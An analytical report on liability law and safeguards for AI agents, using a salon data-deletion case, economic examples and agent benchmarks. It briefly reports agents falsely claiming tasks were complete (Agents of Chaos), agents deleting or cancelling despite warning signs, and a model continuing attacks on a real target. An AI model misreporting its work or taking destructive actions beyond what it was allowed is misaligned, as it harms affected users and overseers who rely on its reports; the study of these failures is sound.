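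Companies also have less reason to learn about accidents they could not fully pay for. Suppose a dangerous platform is certain to cause the $200,000 loss, and the developer in the original example has only $50,000. Staying ignorant costs it an expected $5,000, so it will not spend $8,000 on testing and the safeguard. The same is true of any developer with less than $80,000, even if the court judges it by what it should have known.

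Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability for companies that a disaster would bankrupt, because taking care can free them from liability altogether. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose between three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected cost if liable | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
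| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer chooses the basic programme, since it can lose no more than its $5 billion. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose that instead, spending $50 million to escape liability. The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but if courts required it, the developer would return to the basic one, because risking bankruptcy has an expected cost of $60 million and complying would cost $200 million. A negligence rule can therefore lead to more care than strict liability does, but not to the right amount.

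Ramakrishnan also expects a negligence rule to give a company's lawyers more influence, because they can tell managers that thorough testing may save the company after a disaster. They could not make that argument under strict liability.

### How court rulings spread knowledge of new risks

A company can't decide whether to test for a danger that nobody has thought of. *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2019) models what happens when a lawsuit reveals a new activity, a new kind of injury or an unsuspected link between the two. The lawsuit alerts everyone to the possibility under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the court also has to say how much care the danger requires, and other companies can use that standard to work out how probable the harm is. Under strict liability, each company would have to investigate the probability at its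 own expense.

Suppose a court requires a $30 check that would always prevent a $20,000 loss. Other companies can infer that the court put the chance of the loss at more than about 1 in 670. Chakravarty and colleagues think this advantage may help explain why negligence is the usual rule in English and American law, even though it costs courts more to apply.

Their model assumes that courts set precise and correct standards. An American jury normally announces who won without explaining which precaution was missing, and a settlement reveals even less. The Therac-25 and Character.AI cases both settled, so neither produced a standard that other developers could learn from. Developers should learn more from written judgments after trials without a jury, or from published investigations of accidents.

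### When test results become evidence

The worked example leaves out what happens to the results after the test. If someone later sues the developer, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand to see the test results. Ramakrishnan argues that this discourages developers from testing, following up on what they find and telling anyone about it. The results may help prove that the product caused the harm. They may also show that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

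In the original example, testing saves a strictly liable developer $12,000. If the developer expected the test records to add more than $12,000 to what it would pay in other lawsuits, it would save money by not testing.

Test records can also give a developer a defence that a company with no test results would lack. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him and that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health. Both sides therefore treat testing as part of reasonable care.

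Compensation and punitive damages depend on different kinds of knowledge. Constructive knowledge, meaning what a company should have known, is enough for compensation, so ignorance is a poor defence there. But juries often award punitive damages because a company knew of a serious danger and disregarded it. A developer that suspects a problem may therefore prefer not to confirm it.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of this problem. Evidence of bad conduct could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Companies would also have more reason to avoid evidence about what caused the harm, since showing that they had been careful would no longer be a defense. He gives the example of a developer that can either let people download a model or keep it on its own servers, where it can record how they use it. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy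 in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. Under negligence, but not strict liability, the developer has to weigh the benefit of being hard to trace against the chance that a jury will consider the riskier release careless. A deployer has much the same reason to log less of its agent's activity.

Customers could reward developers for testing if they could judge the results. Shavell imagines a product that costs $10 to make and causes its buyer an average of $9 in accidents. A safer version costs $12 and causes an average of $3. Buyers who know the risks prefer the safer version because it costs them $15 instead of $19. Buyers who cannot tell them apart choose the cheaper one, so companies gain nothing by making the safer one. A booking firm buying an agent is in that position if developers keep their error rates secret, and the salons do not choose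 the agent at all.

Ramakrishnan argues that the problem is particularly serious for AI because the developers of the most advanced models have most of the expertise needed to discover the risks. Makers of cars and chemicals also worry about lawsuits, but regulators can order them to run tests or provide information.

### Evidence from other industries

Evidence about how companies respond to liability rules is limited. Ramakrishnan relies partly on legal scholarship about toxic substances, including Wendy Wagner's article *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). This scholarship explains why a chemical company might rationally avoid testing, but it doesn't show how often companies do so.

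For about a decade, some General Motors cars had a faulty ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. After recalling the cars in 2014, the company hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. Some employees told him they had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want notes. Valukas could not find anyone who had given that instruction. A 2008 company presentation had also advised staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports.

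Fear of creating evidence therefore seems to have affected what General Motors employees wrote down, even though a safety regulator oversaw the company throughout. This probably harmed others besides future claimants, because engineers may not connect one failure with another when their colleagues leave no notes.

Lawsuits have also uncovered information. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private lawyers' investigations sometimes directly helped start car recalls. He also quotes a summary of research suggesting that reputational damage deters a company more than the money it pays after losing a lawsuit. If so, switching from negligence to strict liability may change companies' behaviour less than the economic models predict, because embarrassing test results would damage their reputations under either rule.

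Together, these examples are better evidence that liability makes companies cautious about recording and sharing what they find than that it stops them from looking.

### Making ignorance more expensive

The most direct remedy is to require testing. A developer cannot benefit from ignorance if it has to run the test anyway. Ramakrishnan favours a legal duty to investigate, with officials or independent experts checking that developers do it properly. California and New York already require developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols, but these laws target catastrophes and would not have helped the salons. A regulator also has to know which tests to require. Developers may run the required tests and avoid looking for other problems, which is a serious weakness when nobody yet knows all the ways an agent can fail.

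Legislatures could instead make companies pay more for harms they failed to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose a harm, or did not employ independent evaluators. Suppose test records would add $15,000 to the developer's expected costs in the original example. Testing would then cost the developer $23,000, while not testing would cost $20,000. If an untested developer had to pay one and a half times the harm it caused, not testing would cost $30,000 and the developer would test. Extra damages would not deter a company that could not pay even the ordinary damages, so Ramakrishnan would also consider making directors personally liable after a catastrophe.

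Courts could also draw an adverse inference, assuming that missing records would have hurt the party that should have had them. American courts allow this when a party destroys evidence, although federal courts generally require proof that it destroyed electronic records on purpose. This rule does not cover a test the developer never ran or a log the deployer never kept. A broader rule could presume that the test would have revealed the danger, or that the log would have shown that the agent did not check. The European directive's presumption about legally required logs is a narrow version of this broader rule.

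Under the presumption, an ignorant developer would pay the same $20,000 as under the "should have known" rule, and nobody would have to reconstruct the results of a test that was never run. The presumption would need to cover only tests and logs worth their cost. Otherwise developers and deployers would collect records mainly to protect themselves in court.

A safe harbour gives companies legal protection if they test and disclose what they find. American aviation has a version for individuals. Pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. NASA has received more than a million reports since the programme began in 1976. But the programme protects pilots from regulatory penalties, not airlines from lawsuits by injured passengers, so it is limited evidence of what protecting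 companies from lawsuits would do.

Such a shield could also leave victims worse off. If a developer could keep all its test results out of court, the salons might lose their best evidence that it knew its agent relied too heavily on names. A narrower protection seems better to me. A developer that promptly told its customers about a flaw and started fixing it would still owe compensation for the harm, but not punitive damages for having known. It would then have less to fear from confirming a suspicion, and the booking firm would get the warning in time to rename the volume.

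## Which checks can be built into an agent, and do they work?

A developer that learns its agent deletes things too readily can choose from six main checks to prevent further losses. A deployer can also add most of them through the agent's instructions and permissions. The salon case shows how much the checks differ in the information they provide.

| Measure | What it can find out | In the salon case |
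|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | What the files and systems within reach already record | Lists the booking service connected to the volume |
| Asking a question | What someone knows or wants but has not written down | Works if it reaches the engineer who moved the service |
| Trial run | What an action would change | Shows that the volume would go, but not that anyone needs it |
| Checking the environment | Whether the agent is working on a test copy or the live system | Fails if the agent relies on the volume's name |
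| Confirmation gate | Whether a person objects | Works if that person knows, or looks up, what uses the volume |
| Narrow permissions | Nothing, but they limit the cost of not knowing | The agent cannot delete the volume, or can do so only after a delay |

Engineers also use a cruder trial run, the "scream test", in which they disconnect something and wait to see who complains. Disconnecting the volume would have interrupted the salons' bookings until someone reconnected it, but would not have destroyed any data. The test is most useful when nobody remembers what a volume is for.

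### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent that does not notice missing information will neither look it up nor ask for it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 coding and database tasks. In each, they removed, made vague or contradicted three to five essential facts. For example, one task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could question another language model playing a colleague, which supplied a fact only if a question targeted it. With all the facts supplied, leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

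Models have improved enormously since that April paper. By 5 December, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking put Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. GPT-5.4, one of the models in the paper, was at 9.7%. (Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% in the ranking but had 24% in the paper, so the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable.)

However, the test makes asking fairly easy, because the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and every task requires questions. A high score therefore does not show that the agent would interrupt an ordinary clean-up to ask about a volume called "test".

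On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. If a deployer let its agent ask questions only at the start, the agent would probably miss many of the gaps.

Even so, asking questions early can help a great deal. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000, and told agents to question a simulated client before starting. Without questions, GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software in 6% of the tasks. It managed 49% with questions and 75% with complete requirements from the start, so asking closed about 62% of the gap caused by missing information. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, at 67%. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, agents sometimes misdescribed it later, in about 3% to 6% of cases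 depending on the model.

Agents ask much less when nobody suggests it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave three research agents questions with important details missing. On the vaguest questions, an agent built on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two asked in at most 2%. Most runs showed no sign that the agent had noticed the gap. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsil surgery from a question about a drug for bleeding, one agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell by half.

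Vague questions did not make the agents' citations significantly less accurate, so a user who checked the sources would have found little wrong. GPT-5.4 is near the bottom of the HiL-Bench ranking, and newer models may well ask for clarification more often.

An agent can also recognise a gap and still not ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models questions with more than one possible meaning. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised more than half of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When simply told to answer, the models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time, and they asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Looking something up can therefore make an agent more likely to proceed without settling the question, as the sample records may have done in the salon case.

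*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should. It used 263 pairs of generated tasks in simulated workplaces. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

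The models they tested held back no more reliably when an action would change data, as a deletion does, than when they were only writing a report. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared during the work, the agent had already seen it and carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

Leading models have also changed since that test. But if the 74% is even roughly typical, more lookups would not prevent most such failures, because the agent already has the fact. The UK institute's replay also suggests this, since telling the model that its target was real did not stop the attacks.

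### What the guessing rates measure

Models differ widely in how readily they admit that they do not know something. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share to which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. In late 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

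The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, so two models with different rates can give the same number of wrong answers. A model that knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 12 wrong answers, and so does a model that knows 40 and guesses on 20% of the rest.

The guessing rate is also a weak guide to whether an agent checks before it acts. Three of those models appear in the HiL-Bench ranking, where Gemini 4 Argon scored 62%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 50%. Opus guesses far more often than Carbon on factual questions but does better on tasks that require asking. The comparison is rough because the settings differed and HiL-Bench also tests coding ability. Still, a low guessing rate would be poor evidence that a developer's agent is careful with storage volumes.

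### Deciding when to ask and when to stop

An agent can also ask too many questions. According to *CONTRA* (2026), an earlier method asks many unnecessary ones, while coding agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary ones. The paper's own method generates programs based on different possible answers to a question and compares how they behave. If the programs all behave the same way, the question is not worth asking.

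*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that agents proceed despite uncertainty partly because of how developers score them. An agent that guesses a record number correctly gets full marks, while one that stops to verify it may run out of steps and get none. The paper proposes a checkpoint outside the model that blocks an action if required information is missing, if the agent cannot confirm the state of the system, or if nobody has explicitly approved a high-impact step. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, the checkpoint blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of authorised scenarios usable.

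These results are encouraging, but there would be many false alarms. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 deletions, 50 of them mistaken, and a checkpoint catches 90% of the mistakes and wrongly stops 8% of the rest. It would stop 45 bad deletions and 796 good ones, so a person reviewing them would find about one real mistake in every 19. The false-alarm rate may be lower in routine work than in test scenarios, but most of the stopped deletions would probably still be harmless.

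### Approvals that nobody reads

People who see mostly harmless permission requests tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the figure does not measure how many were approved without being read.

Anthropic also found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

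A review may not be worth its cost when the reviewer is tired. In the earlier example of an agent that is wrong once in 200 deletions, a $25 question to an attentive colleague saved $95 on average. A tired reviewer who catches 20% of mistakes instead of 95% saves only $20, which is less than the review costs. Clicking "approve" without reading costs less, but it prevents no mistakes and leaves a record that makes it look as if somebody checked.

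Questions also cause delay. A question sent at night can go unanswered until morning, as it would have in the Davos case. Some checks also compromise privacy. An agent that opens customer records to see whether they are real exposes those records, and its log may keep a copy. In the salon case, listing the connected services would have been a better check and would have revealed nothing about any customer.

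A more serious objection is that constant questions shift responsibility to a user who cannot judge what the right answer is. If the agent had asked the engineer who wanted more space whether to delete a test volume, the engineer would probably have said yes, and the agent's developer could later have pointed to that approval.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, compares such prompts to an automated vehicle handing control back to its driver. Responsibility might return to the user, but only if the user can intervene. By that reasoning, approval from someone who lacked the relevant facts should shift little responsibility to them. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, examines whether users can answer an agent's questions, and warns that excess questions can waste their effort without improving the result. In the salon case, the agent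 could usefully have asked whoever last changed the volume's connections.

### Yao's standard and the confident error

Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would turn several of these measures into legal duties for developers:

- **Verification before high-risk actions.** The agent describes the action and gets confirmation if it is irreversible, affects third parties, commits significant money or has legal consequences.
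- **Visible uncertainty.** The agent shows where its information came from and how reliable it is whenever someone might rely on it for an important decision.
- **Repeated checks against the user's goal.** During long or sensitive tasks, the agent confirms that its work still serves what the user asked for.
- **Tamper-evident logs.** The developer or deployer keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a court may hold gaps in them against whichever company controlled the logging.

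Even if a user knowingly let the agent work autonomously, that choice would not excuse the developer for every serious action that followed.

The confirmation gate depends on the type of action, not on whether the agent has doubts, so it applies even when the agent is confidently wrong. It would probably have prevented the losses in the Davos and PocketOS cases, because anyone asked to approve a 24,000-franc sponsorship, or a deletion that nobody had requested, would have seen the problem.

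The salon deletion is harder to catch. The agent would have asked for confirmation, but it would have described the volume as disposable test data. It might have reported 98% confidence, which was a fair estimate. The deletion would also have passed a check against the user's goal, because it freed up space as the engineer wanted. The log would have helped only afterwards.

The confirmation request would catch this error only if it included facts that did not come from the agent's own reasoning, such as an automatic list of the services using the volume. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on an agent's account. In its two-week laboratory study, agents sometimes reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

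Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard and that users may get used to the gates and pay less attention to them. He considers the standard practical for courts because they can verify that a gate or log exists without assessing the quality of the agent's output. But a developer could install a gate that tells the user nothing useful, so a court would also have to examine what the gate displays.

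Narrow permissions work even if everyone involved is confidently wrong. If the booking firm had allowed only deletions that it could undo for 48 hours, the salons' complaints would have revealed the mistake in time. The firm would have had to store the data for two more days. Such a limit is probably the best protection against a deletion made with confidence, but it cannot recall an email or a payment.

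### What guidance, standards and insurers ask for

Singapore's IMDA published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit each agent's tools and access, to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and to check that human oversight remains effective, because people tend to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while. It is voluntary, but a claimant could use it as evidence of what a reasonable deployer would have done.

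The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules would not normally apply to the salon agent.

Technical standards for agents are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST announced an initiative whose priorities, according to Shapira and colleagues, include agents' identity, authorisation and security. Such standards should help deployers restrict what an agent can do, but they would not specify when it should ask a question.

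Insurers have no common requirement for such checks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a deployer's ordinary liability policy may not cover its agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance to its own standard, AIUC-1, which calls for independent testing, activity logs and restrictions on the actions an agent can take.

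Yao suggests that insurers could charge less for agents with his safeguards. To set the discounts fairly, insurers would need to know which checks prevent losses. An insurer with claims from many deployers could eventually learn this, but a single booking firm may never see enough accidents to tell.
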